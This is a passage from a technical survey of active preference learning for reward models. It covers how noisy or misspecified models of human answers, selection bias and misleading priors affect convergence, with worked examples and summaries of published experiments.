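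The proof uses the confidence bound for fixed designs, but the rule chooses its questions adaptively. In this example, each answer affects the estimate of only one weight, so a bound that holds for every number of answers at once should repair the argument, with an extra logarithmic factor. It isn't clear that the same repair would work when questions share weights.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH), which records human preferences between replies. They trained only a linear reward, using features from a frozen language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

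| Method | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Highest overall |
| D-optimal selection | Good early, then little further progress |
| Smallest estimated margin | Poor early, close to the greedy rule later |

In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen responses, and the greedy rule's average scores were higher than those of all five alternatives. Some of the confidence intervals for its advantage included zero, and its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

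These tests used the greedy rule, so they don't confirm the main theorem. Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm that has the guarantee on synthetic data only, and they started it with 75 answers instead of the number in the theorem. After about 10,000 answers, and again after 20,000, it had settled more of the 100 pairs than the alternatives had. Always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated margin did worst, because the hard pairs differed in few directions and the learner neglected the other directions.

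### The guarantees compared

In the table, n is the number of answers, d the number of features or dimensions, C the channel capacity and κ the smallest P(1 − P) in the pool. All but the last two rows concern learners that choose each question after seeing the previous answers. All results except that of Dagan and colleagues assume independent errors. The results about w also assume that the true reward lies inside the learner's model.

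| Result | Main assumptions | Rate | Quantity controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnashev and Zigangirov | One unknown number, fixed error rate p | Falls by a factor of ½ + √(p(1 − p)) per answer | Bound on the probability of an error above Δ |
| Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman | One unknown target, fixed noise, any split available | C bits per answer | Expected entropy |
| Dagan and colleagues | At most k false answers | About H + k·H₂ questions | Average number of questions to find the item |
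| Pallone and colleagues | Fixed noise, ideal split always available | C bits per answer | Expected entropy of w |
| Canal and colleagues | Logistic noise, free choice of boundary | O(d·log(1/ε) + d²·log(1/ε)/(ε·k_min²)) questions | Volume of the belief |
| Paninski | Smooth model, compact parameter set, n → ∞ | Error falls like 1/√n with the best constant for volume | Covariance of the belief |
| D-optimal design | Logistic noise, fixed pool, shares set in advance | Variance of about d/(κn) at most | Largest error in any margin |
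| Zhao and Jun, algorithm in rounds | Logistic noise, fixed pool, no ties | ρ* times logarithms, plus terms that include d²/κ | Probability that any pair has the wrong sign |

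## When people's errors do not follow the noise model

The rates in the last section hold only if the learner knows how people make mistakes. Suppose now that the reward really is w·Φ but that the answers don't follow the logistic model. After n answers, the learner's belief is

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) · P(answer 1 | w) · … · P(answer n | w)

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·w·ψ))

The number β describes how decisive the person is, and the earlier sections set it to 1. People's answers can depart from the noise model in several ways.

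| Departure | Example | What is wrong in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Different noise level | The person is more or less decisive than the designer assumed | The value of β |
| Slips | The person presses the wrong button once in ten times, even when the choice is easy | The logistic curve, which predicts almost no errors at large margins |
| Persistent errors | The person misjudges the same pair in the same way every time | The product, which treats answers as independent |
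| Errors that depend on the question | The person remembers only the end of each clip | The assumption that only w·ψ matters |
| Forced ties | The person picks the left option when both seem equal | The probability of ½ at a margin of zero |
| Fatigue or drift | Errors become more common, or tastes change | The use of one β and one w for all n answers |
| Disagreement | Several people answer | The use of one w for all people |

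### One mistake can remove the true w

A learner that treats answers as certain replaces every P with 0 or 1. The first wrong answer multiplies the probability of the true w by zero, and no later answer can raise it above zero. If 10% of answers are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 answers is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

On the circle, suppose the person's true angle is 50° and they get only the second question wrong. The learner then keeps the arc from −90° to 0° instead of the one from 0° to 90°. Each later answer is correct and narrows the arc towards 0°, the end nearest to 50°. After 20 answers the arc is 0.0003° wide and 50° away from the true angle.

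The learner cannot detect this mistake, because every halving question splits the remaining arc and either answer agrees with some w inside it. Only questions whose answers the arc already determines could expose the mistake, and active selection avoids them. Random questions would eventually include one whose answer contradicts the arc. The learner still satisfies the convergence theorem's bound, because it has removed as much volume as any strategy could.

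Early mistakes cause the largest errors. If all other answers are right, a mistake on the second answer leaves an error of up to 90°, while a mistake on the tenth leaves at most 0.35°. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one mistake in the first five answers is 41%.

### A wrong noise level

A logistic learner never sets the probability of the true w to zero, but it can still update too much or too little on each answer. In one example, two weight vectors start out equally probable, and a question has opposite margins under them. The person errs 27% of the time, but the learner assumes 5%, which corresponds to setting β to 3 instead of 1. If the learner asks the question five times, most of the answers are wrong in about one case in eight, and the learner then gives the wrong vector a probability of at least 95%. With the right β, a three-to-two majority of wrong answers would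 give that vector a probability of only 73%.

Overestimating a person's error rate slows learning. If the person errs 5% of the time but the learner assumes 27%, the learner needs at least three answers to become 95% sure, when one would be enough with the correct rate.

With only two candidates, more answers eventually correct either mistake, but with a continuous range of directions, a wrong β can bias the result permanently. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and a w of length at most 1, and asks about speed alone and clearance alone equally often. The person's true angle is 20°, and they are three times as decisive as the model allows. The learner can't match both observed frequencies, so its estimate settles on the best compromise, 27.5°, and more answers only narrow the estimate around that angle. If the questions' directions were spread evenly, the error would vanish by symmetry, but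 a learner that selects its questions rarely spreads them this way.

The simplest remedy is to estimate the noise level together with the direction. Bıyık and Sadigh's method partly does this. Its belief includes vectors shorter than the maximum length, so the learner can adapt to people who err more often than a vector of maximum length predicts. It can't adapt to people who err less often unless the designer raises the maximum.

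Slips need a second parameter, because no length of w can produce errors on easy questions while keeping most answers reliable. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε for reasons unrelated to the options, the model becomes

P(A | w) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β·w·ψ))

With ε = 0.1, no answer can change the odds between two weight vectors by more than a factor of 9. Under the plain logistic model, an answer to a question with margins of +5 and −5 changes them by a factor of 148. If that answer was a slip and the later questions have margins of only 0.5, the plain learner needs about 50 more answers on average to bring the odds back to where they were, compared with about 27 for the learner that allows for slips.

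If the person fits this larger model, both the greedy bound and Paninski's convergence theorem can still apply, since neither requires the logistic formula. But the learner has to ask questions with a range of margins, because at a single margin it can't tell slips from indecision. The belief may also stop being log-concave, which makes sampling harder.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a question helps only if the person's errors are independent from one answer to the next. At a margin of 1, a majority of 11 independent answers is right about 95% of the time. If a single random error affects all 11 answers equally, the answers are identical and the chance that they are wrong is still 27%. The learner still multiplies 11 likelihoods and arrives at odds of about 60,000 to 1, when the answers justify only 2.7 to 1.

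Partial persistence also limits the benefit of repeating a question. If any two answers to the same question have correlation r, then n answers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For r = 0.2, this never exceeds five, however many times the question is asked.

A designer can't detect persistent errors just by repeating questions. Someone who errs independently 27% of the time gives the same answer twice in 61% of cases. Someone who always gives the same answer may be reliable or may make the same error each time. Telling these cases apart requires different pairs that test the same weights. Such pairs can also average out the errors, as long as the person's errors on different pairs are independent. If every clip makes fast movements look slower than they are, the errors all point the same way, and new pairs don't help.

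Stored datasets make all label noise persistent. Zhao and Jun point out that each pair in Anthropic's HH data has one fixed label, so the randomness in their 50 runs comes from how they split the data into training and test sets. A stored dataset therefore can't test the final stage of their round-based algorithm, which needs new answers to questions that have already been asked.

### How selection concentrates errors

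Learners that pick the questions with the most uncertain answers end up using near-ties, where people make the most mistakes. If every ψ has length 1, a fairly decisive person with β = 5 and a true angle of 50° errs on about 9% of random questions. On the five halving questions from the first example, this person's error rates are 4%, 2%, 39%, 18% and 37%, averaging 20%. Once the learner has narrowed w to an arc of 11.25°, every further halving question has an error rate of at least 38%.

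A learner that uses the logistic model with the right β gives later answers little weight because they are close to coin flips. If a designer instead measures a 9% error rate on random questions and enters it as a constant, every answer changes the learner's odds by a factor of ten, which is too much for answers that are nearly random.

In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis on learners that choose their own data, Zhu (2023) proves a lower bound on the error that this attraction to noise can cause. Some learners that predict yes-or-no labels request a label whenever they can't tell whether "yes" is more or less likely than "no". If many cases are exact coin flips, these learners can use up their labels on them, even though both predictions are equally good there. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, Zhu constructs a problem in which every such learner has excess error at least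 on the order of 1/B.

His remedy lets the classifier abstain from a prediction, at a cost of ½ − γ, slightly less than the error rate of guessing. The learner then doesn't have to find out which side of one half a probability lies on. It only has to estimate the probability to within about γ/2, which takes of the order of 1/γ² labels. To bring the excess error down to ε, the whole algorithm needs about

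θ·D/γ² labels, times a power of log(1/ε)

D measures how rich the set of candidate functions is, and θ measures how widely candidates can disagree when they are similar. For linear functions with d features, both are at most on the order of d. Without abstention, the number of questions can grow like 1/ε².

For preferences, abstaining would mean treating two options as equally good when their margin is small. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 0.025, so 1/γ² is 1,600. This is still a lot of answers, but the number no longer keeps growing as the margin approaches zero. Abstention limits how many answers the learner needs when the noise is known, but it doesn't by itself correct a wrong noise model, because the guarantee assumes that the true answer probabilities are among the learner's candidates. Zhu relaxes this assumption in an extension.

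### Ties, fatigue and changing tastes

Someone who sees no difference between two options but has to choose may always pick the one on the left, and the learner then treats this habit as a preference. One remedy is to let the person abstain. Another is to show the options in random order, which makes each equally likely to be chosen, as the logistic model predicts at a margin of zero.

An "about equal" answer is more informative because it shows the learner that the margin is small. Bıyık and colleagues found in their 2019 simulations that offering this answer sped up learning. The greedy bound for volume removal holds for three possible answers as well as two, provided that the learner correctly models when people call two options equal.

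When people tire, no single noise level fits the whole session. If someone's error rate rises from 5% to 25% over 60 questions, a learner that assumes 15% throughout gives too little weight to the early answers and too much to the late ones. Active selection makes this worse because it asks the hardest questions last, when the person is tired.

If the person's tastes change, old answers become misleading. In the example with two weight vectors and 27% errors, suppose the person switches from the first vector to the second after 20 answers. The learner then needs about 20 more answers on average just to return to even odds. It could give old answers less weight, for example by multiplying their weights by 0.95 each time a new one arrives. The filter used by Zhou and Biyik has a similar effect because it widens the belief before each update. But a learner that can follow changing tastes can't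 also converge, because its belief stops narrowing. With a factor of 0.95, for example, the total weight of all answers never exceeds 20.

### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Researchers often test learners with a simulated teacher, a program that answers from a known reward function. Until 2021, most of these programs never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect teacher, each differing from a perfect one in one way.

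| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than a threshold |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Myopic | Multiplies the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it |

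The myopic teacher gives an event 20 steps before the end of a clip only 12% as much weight as one at the end. It makes the same errors every time, so repeating a question can't reveal them.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods that learn a neural-network reward from comparisons, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Stoc can be hard for them even though both use the logistic model, which Stoc follows, because a correct likelihood doesn't make the answers more informative, and these methods fit networks to the answers without keeping a full belief.

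On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the perfect teacher. An "equal" answer sets the training target to a probability of ½ for each clip, which pulls the predicted margin towards zero. A forced choice between two almost equal clips pushes the margin away from zero, even when the choice is correct.

### Batch cutting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, give a method that tolerates a stated number of wrong answers without modelling how they arise. The learner keeps a set of reward functions that are still possible, here neural networks, and reduces it in rounds:

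1. It draws 16 networks from the set.
2. It plans movements using the networks' average reward, cuts them into segments, and looks for pairs of segments on which the networks disagree. A pair qualifies only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest. The person answers ten such pairs.
3. Every network gets one vote for each of the ten answers it agrees with. The learner keeps the networks with enough votes.

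If the learner requires all ten votes, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true reward, as on the circle. The designer therefore sets a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of wrong answers expected in any batch, and the learner keeps every network with at least (1 − γ)·10 votes, rounded down. With γ = 0.2, eight votes are enough. The true reward agrees with every correct answer, so the learner keeps it after any batch with at most two wrong ones.

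This proof doesn't depend on which answers are wrong or why. Persistent errors, errors on near-ties and deliberately wrong answers all count the same, so the guarantee covers cases where any method based on averaging would fail.

Its weakness is that the limit on wrong answers applies to every batch. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten exceeds a limit of two wrong answers 32% of the time. Over dozens of batches, the learner is almost certain to discard the true reward at some point. Larger batches would help because their share of errors varies less. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.2, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 answers would exceed the limit.

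The lemma also says nothing about how quickly the learner removes wrong rewards. Setting γ to 1 would satisfy it by keeping everything. Xie and colleagues do bound the number of questions needed to predict all but a share ε of comparisons correctly with probability 1 − δ:

O( ζ·(d·log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ))·log(1/ε) )

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the reward functions can produce, and ζ plays a role similar to Zhu's θ. This bound assumes that every answer is correct. The tolerant version provably keeps the true reward as long as the limit holds, but it has no proven rate of learning.

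In simulation, the method performed well despite errors. The baseline learned the reward using PEBBLE's approach. The table gives the average score over five runs as a share of the score achieved with the true reward.

| Task | Method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Baseline | 96% | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| | Batch cutting | 93% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
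| Walking on two legs | Baseline | 94% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| | Batch cutting | 97% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Humanoid standing up | Baseline | 51% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| | Batch cutting | 64% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

These tests favoured the method in two ways. Xie and colleagues set γ to the actual error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. They also produced that rate within each batch by flipping randomly chosen labels. If they flipped exactly two labels in every ten at a rate of 20%, every batch met the lemma's condition. But knowing the exact rate may not matter much. In the walking task with 20% errors, γ = 0.3 did about as well as 0.2, while γ = 0 did much worse.

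The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of voting. According to the appendix of *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, the baseline used three networks, while batch cutting used 16. The baseline also used a logistic curve whose steepness was fixed for each task and was highest in the cart task, where the baseline lost the most. A steep curve penalises the learner heavily for disagreeing with a flipped label, so some of the damage may come from a wrong noise level. Adding a slip rate to the baseline would show how much.

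The method also needs more answers than most people would give about one robot. It used between 300 and 1,000 per task when the answers were error-free, and between 400 and 1,500 at a 20% error rate.

### Tests with human answers

In a study in their 2018 paper, Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people each answer 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing a ball towards two baskets, all chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving, and about 100 gave reasonable convergence for tossing. Bıyık and Sadigh judged this from the robot's behaviour and the learned weights.

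Some users weren't sure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the learner remained less certain of their weights than of other users' weights. A logistic learner should respond to indecision this way. But the study didn't include random questions, so it can't show whether choosing the questions saved these users any effort.

Pooling people's answers is risky. Of ten users, three preferred the red basket and seven preferred the green one. A learner that combined their answers to a direct comparison would get 70% for green and infer a single person with a mild preference for green, a margin of 0.85, which may not describe any of the ten. More answers from the same group would only increase the learner's confidence in this estimate.

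Zhou and Biyik compared active and random questions using answers from a crowd. None of the methods they tested did better with active questions, although the ensemble had done so in simulation. Disagreement within the crowd could explain the difference, because a learner that assumes a single w keeps rating a pair as informative when people disagree about it. However, none of the methods predicted the crowd's preferences well, so better questions may not have been able to help much, and the result is stronger evidence against the reward model than against active selection.

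Zhao and Jun's HH results suggest the opposite, since their greedy rule beat the other selection rules on real human labels. The rule that always picks the smallest estimated margin started poorly, which also fits the argument that near-ties are bad questions to start with.

For language models, there may be another reason selection helps little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on comparisons between its own new responses. It tests a rule that selects prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filters response pairs by estimated reward margin. With the same number of comparisons, random selection was hard to beat. The paper suggests that a strong model's own responses may already provide many relevant comparisons, which would leave active selection little to add even if every label were correct.

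## When the reward model itself is wrong

With a wrong noise level or persistent errors, the learner still had a true w to find. No true w exists if the person cares about something the features leave out, or if their reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. A true w can also exist but have zero probability under the initial belief. In these last three cases the model is misspecified, the opposite of realisable.

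The belief still narrows as answers come in. Let qᵢ be the share of the learner's questions that are question i, and Pᵢ the true probability that the person answers A to it. If these shares settle down, the belief ends up at the w that minimises

Σ qᵢ · KL(Pᵢ ‖ P(A | w, ψᵢ))

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probability is from the true one, and is zero only when the two are equal. If some w gets every probability right, it minimises the sum whatever the shares are, so the choice of questions affects only how fast the learner converges to it. If no w does, the shares determine which errors count most, so the choice of questions also affects which w the learner converges to.

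### A value that levels off

Suppose the household robot's owner values each unit of speed at 1. Clearance is measured in units of 10 cm and is worth 1.5 per unit, up to a maximum of 1.386, because the owner sees no benefit in more than about 9 cm. One unit and three units of clearance are therefore both worth 1.386, which is more than one unit of speed. The owner gives unlimited answers that follow the logistic model for these true rewards, but the learner assumes that every unit of clearance is worth the same.

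If the learner asks about clearance only in steps of three units, the owner prefers the larger clearance 80% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1.386)) = 0.8. The learner converts the 80% into a margin of 1.386, divides by three and infers that clearance is worth 0.46 a unit. It correctly learns from other questions that speed is worth 1 a unit, so it wrongly ranks one unit of speed above one unit of clearance. With steps of one unit, the owner also prefers the larger clearance 80% of the time, but the learner infers that clearance is worth 1.386 a unit and ranks the two correctly.

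If it mixes the two step sizes, the estimate settles where the weighted errors cancel:

Σ qᵢ · xᵢ · [0.8 − 1/(1 + exp(−w·xᵢ))] = 0

Here xᵢ is the size of the step and w is the inferred value of one unit of clearance.

| Share of one-unit questions | Inferred value per unit | Order of speed and clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | Wrong |
| 10% | 0.48 | Wrong |
| 50% | 0.59 | Wrong |
| 87% | 1.00 | Tied |
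| 90% | 1.08 | Right |
| 100% | 1.39 | Right |

In every row the belief narrows to a point, so the volume removed approaches 100% whether the order is right or wrong.

The two selection rules lead to different rows. Once the belief is narrow, information gain is proportional to x²·P(1 − P). At an estimate of 0.46, a three-unit question looks six times as informative as a one-unit question, so the learner keeps asking three-unit questions and stays at 0.46. At an estimate of 1.386, the one-unit question looks slightly better (0.16 against 0.14), so a learner that starts there stays there. The two questions look equally informative at an estimate of about 1.32. Volume removal picks the question with the less predictable answer, which is the one-unit question at either estimate. It ends up with the right order only by luck, because if the owner cared only about clearances above 20 cm, one-unit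 questions would lead the learner to estimate that clearance is worthless.

### Missing features and excluded weights

A missing feature has a similar effect. Suppose the owner values speed at 1 per unit but dislikes noise, which the designers left out of the model. If every faster movement is also louder, and the noise from each extra unit of speed lowers the owner's reward by 0.6, the learner infers that speed is worth 0.4. If the questions compare only movements that are equally loud, it infers 1. The estimate of 0.4 works for this robot but undervalues speed for a robot with a quieter motor.

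A belief that excludes the true w can distort the estimates of other weights. Suppose the designers assume that nobody dislikes speed, so the initial belief rules out negative weights for it. The owner's true weights are −0.5 for speed and 1 for clearance. If one option in every question has one more unit of both than the other, the margin is 0.5, and the belief settles on non-negative weights that add up to 0.5. The estimated weight for clearance is then at most 0.5, half the true value. Questions about clearance alone would have given the correct value of 1.

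### Why selected answers can be worse than random ones

If the learner draws its questions at random from the comparisons the robot will face, it ends up with the w that predicts those comparisons best, as measured by average log-likelihood. This w may still be wrong, as in the 50% row. A learner that selects its questions ends up with the w that best predicts the selected comparisons, which may be unusual.

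*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compares how a skewed sample affects a correct and an incorrect class of models. The skew does not harm the correct class, because its structure carries over to inputs it has not seen, but the incorrect class predicts much worse.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, describe the problem as optimising the wrong objective. A learner normally minimises its average error on the answers it has, because this estimates its average error on the whole population. Active selection biases this estimate, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias as long as they remain the same fraction of the pool. Few researchers correct for this. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks, and only two mentioned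 the bias. They also point out that one traditional defence, that a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose its data, assumes a well-specified model.

### Weighting the answers

Importance weighting corrects the bias by giving more weight to answers from under-sampled questions. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that active learners are well placed to do this because they choose their own questions, so they can know the exact probability of each choice and use its inverse as the weight.

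Suppose 90% of the robot's future comparisons involve one unit of clearance and 10% involve three, but the learner asks them in the opposite proportions. Without weighting the answers, it infers 0.48. If it multiplies the log-likelihood of each one-unit answer by 9 and that of each three-unit answer by 1/9, it infers 1.08, the same value it would infer if it had asked in the right proportions.

The weighting increases variance. Of 1,000 answers, the 100 about one unit now carry 90% of the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 123. The learner therefore has roughly the precision of 123 equally weighted answers.

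Weighting also fails if some questions have no chance of selection, because no weight can replace a missing answer. Greedy selection gives every question except the top one a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two remedies. The learner can pick a random question with a small probability ε, or it can turn the scores into probabilities and draw from those. For a pool of N questions, of which the learner will ask M, they give the m-th answer the weight

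1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the learner chose that question. If all remaining questions are equally likely, every weight is 1. The formula allows for the fact that the learner never repeats a question, which would bias ordinary importance weights.

With a large pool, the first remedy nearly cancels the benefit of greedy selection. Let N be 500,000, M be 1,000 and ε be 0.1. A randomly picked question has a weight of about 10, while a greedily picked one has an average weight of about 0.001. Of the 1,000 answers, the 100 or so to randomly picked questions therefore carry nearly all the weight. Drawing from softer probabilities keeps the weights closer together but makes the questions less informative on average.

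Whether weighting improves the final model depends on how flexible the model is. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, and weighting lowered the test error even though the weighted estimates varied a lot. They also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify images. Weighting removed the bias there without adding variance, yet the network did slightly worse on new images. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Overfitting makes the error measured on the training data too low, while active selection makes it too high by picking hard cases. Weighting removes only the second bias. A linear reward with a few features resembles the straight line, so weighting should help it more than it helps a neural reward model, but these experiments didn't use preferences.

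*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) estimates a statistical quantity and uses a model's predictions only to choose which cases to label and to reduce variance, so a bad model makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it. With a deliberately misspecified linear model on surgical data, the method's effective sample sizes at three budgets were 85, 241 and 362, compared with 76, 208 and 304 for the classical method. A preference learner can't separate choosing questions from estimation so easily, because the model it uses to choose questions is usually also the reward model it is trying to learn.

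### Choosing questions with the misfit in mind

Another approach is to change the selection rule. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start from a decomposition of the prediction error. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best function in the learner's class and f̂ the function it has learned. Averaged over the test situations, the squared error is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2·E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

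The first term is the misfit, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the estimation error. The third is positive if the misfit and the estimation error tend to point the same way, and negative if they tend to offset each other. Tang and colleagues call these cases amplification and de-amplification.

In the clearance example, suppose the tests involve one and three units equally often. The best linear fit by squared error then has a slope of 0.55. For a learner that has settled on a slope of 0.46, the misfit term is 0.38, the estimation term is 0.04 and the third term is zero. The third term is always zero for a linear class with unrestricted weights, because the errors of the best linear fit are uncorrelated with every function in the class. De-amplification can therefore matter only for non-linear models or restricted weights.

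Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, building on earlier work by Amortila and colleagues. It has the form

C · (B² + sampling term − a multiple of Â)

C is the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in testing to its frequency in training, B is the largest misfit, and Â measures de-amplification on the training questions. Unrepresentative questions therefore multiply the effect of the misfit. In the weighting example, C is 9, and it becomes infinite if the learner never asks about one unit. The bound is loose. With 1,000 candidate functions, outcomes between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the sampling term is at least 0.42 after 1,000 answers. Multiplying it by 9 gives at least 3.8, close to the maximum possible squared error of 4.

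They derive two selection rules from this analysis. The first, R-I, multiplies information gain by a factor that is higher for questions that bring the training set closer to the test distribution. The second, R-IDeA, adds a factor for de-amplification. Because f̄ is unknown, the learner trains a second function to fit the answers while differing from the first function, and favours questions on which the two functions give different results.

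| Task | Deliberate misfit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Straight line fitted to a quadratic | R-IDeA best, then R-I; both beat random questions and information gain |
| Locating sources of a signal | Misspecified signal model | R-IDeA best, with the least representative questions |
| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Misspecified drug model | R-IDeA best, with the least representative questions |

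These results only partly support the theory. In the regression task, the model was a straight line, so the third term should vanish, and R-IDeA's advantage probably came from a smaller estimation error. In the other two tasks, the winning rule chose the least representative questions, although representativeness was one of its aims. Tang and colleagues attribute its success there to de-amplification. They acknowledge that they don't know how tight the bound is and that the settings for the three aims affect one another.

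Both rules also require knowing the test distribution, which for a preference learner means knowing which comparisons the robot will face. These experiments used numerical outcomes rather than choices between two options.

### Does a small modelling error stay small?

Every model of a person is slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this for demonstrations, where the learner infers a reward from what a person does, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume that a true reward exists within the class of rewards the learner considers and that only the model of behaviour is wrong.

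Hong and colleagues first show that, when actions are continuous, there is always a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, a kind of deviation that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

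Their second result is a guarantee. If the log-probability of every action curves downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least c, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

This leaves out sampling error, because it compares the estimate with the one that the correct model would give on the same data.

Neither result transfers directly to comparisons. The first uses a construction that needs continuous actions, but a comparison has only two answers, so a small divergence limits how much either answer's probability can change. The second requires curvature in every direction, but a single logistic answer provides none perpendicular to ψ. A similar bound would need enough curvature on average over the questions. Even then, c could be tiny because the logistic curve is almost flat at large margins. If someone picks the better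 option 99% of the time at a true margin of 10, a logistic learner infers a margin of 4.6.

Hong and colleagues tested the guarantee on grid-based navigation tasks and a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who overestimate their control, undervalue later rewards or are still learning the game. Small errors in modelling these people led to small reward errors. They also trained a model to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The reward error fell steadily as the learner's assumed model moved closer to this imitation.

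Large modelling errors can mislead the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a person deviates from rational choice with learners that always assume noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between types of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they can't see the larger one farther away, and a learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal.

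### A linear reward that stops improving

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) provides direct evidence about preferences, though only from simulated people. The application is assistive robots such as exoskeletons. The person tries a control setting, the robot measures outcomes such as effort, and the person compares the new outcomes with the previous ones. The learner must also find out which outcomes each setting produces.

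Park and Collins simulated 30 users, usually with eight outcomes each, whose rewards were smooth but non-linear. They compared a linear reward model with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can take almost any smooth shape. Both learners used the same selection rule. The linear model stalled with more than 10% of its predicted preferences wrong, while the Gaussian process kept improving. The tests used the users' true preferences, so noise in the test answers can't explain the difference.

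The choice of questions also mattered. With the Gaussian process, reaching 10% error took an average of 958 questions with random selection, 563 with information gain and 413 with a new rule called Boundary Lookahead. This rule looks one step ahead and favours settings whose results should reduce uncertainty about many other close comparisons. At two minutes per question, 413 questions would still take almost 14 hours. On pairs with at least a moderate difference in reward, about 50 questions were enough.

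Choosing questions by information gain did worse than choosing them at random on the easiest pairs and with the largest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that in a large space, the method favors regions where the candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. So a flexible model can remove the misfit and still give the selection rule a poor basis for choosing questions.

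The simulated users' rewards came from the same kind of function that the learner assumed. This favours the Gaussian process, so Park and Collins repeated the test with three other families of users.

| Simulated users | Preference error after 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Same family as the learner | 6.9% |
| Rougher Gaussian process | 6.8% |
| Sum of low-order polynomials | 6.4% |
| Random neural network | 7.7% |

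Flexibility didn't make up for missing information. When Park and Collins hid outcomes that affected the reward, the error rose sharply, but adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. They advise designers to keep any feature that is moderately likely to matter.

### A misleading prior

A prior can also mislead the learner without excluding the truth. This often happens when a robot learns from demonstrations before it asks questions. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The robot then starts asking questions with a confident but wrong belief about how much distance from people matters.

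Enough answers will correct a mistaken prior, so it slows convergence without changing the limit, but the delay can be long. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 carries as much information about a weight as 44 near-tie answers with ψ of length 1. After 44 such answers, the estimate has moved only about halfway from the prior's value to the true one.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) removes the misleading part of the learner's belief before the first question. An existing method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The learner keeps its belief about the well-taught features, makes it flat for the poorly taught ones, and concentrates it near zero for the irrelevant ones. When the learner then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the poorly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about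 them.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the learner started from ten demonstrations. Compared with standard active learning, the corrected prior raised the reward of the chosen movements by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. If the diagnosis wrongly marked a feature as poorly taught, the learner discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

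Merker and colleagues also told people which features to focus on when answering. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected prior and this guidance each improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001), and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the study gave the learner the correct diagnosis, so it didn't test diagnosis, which is the step most likely to fail.

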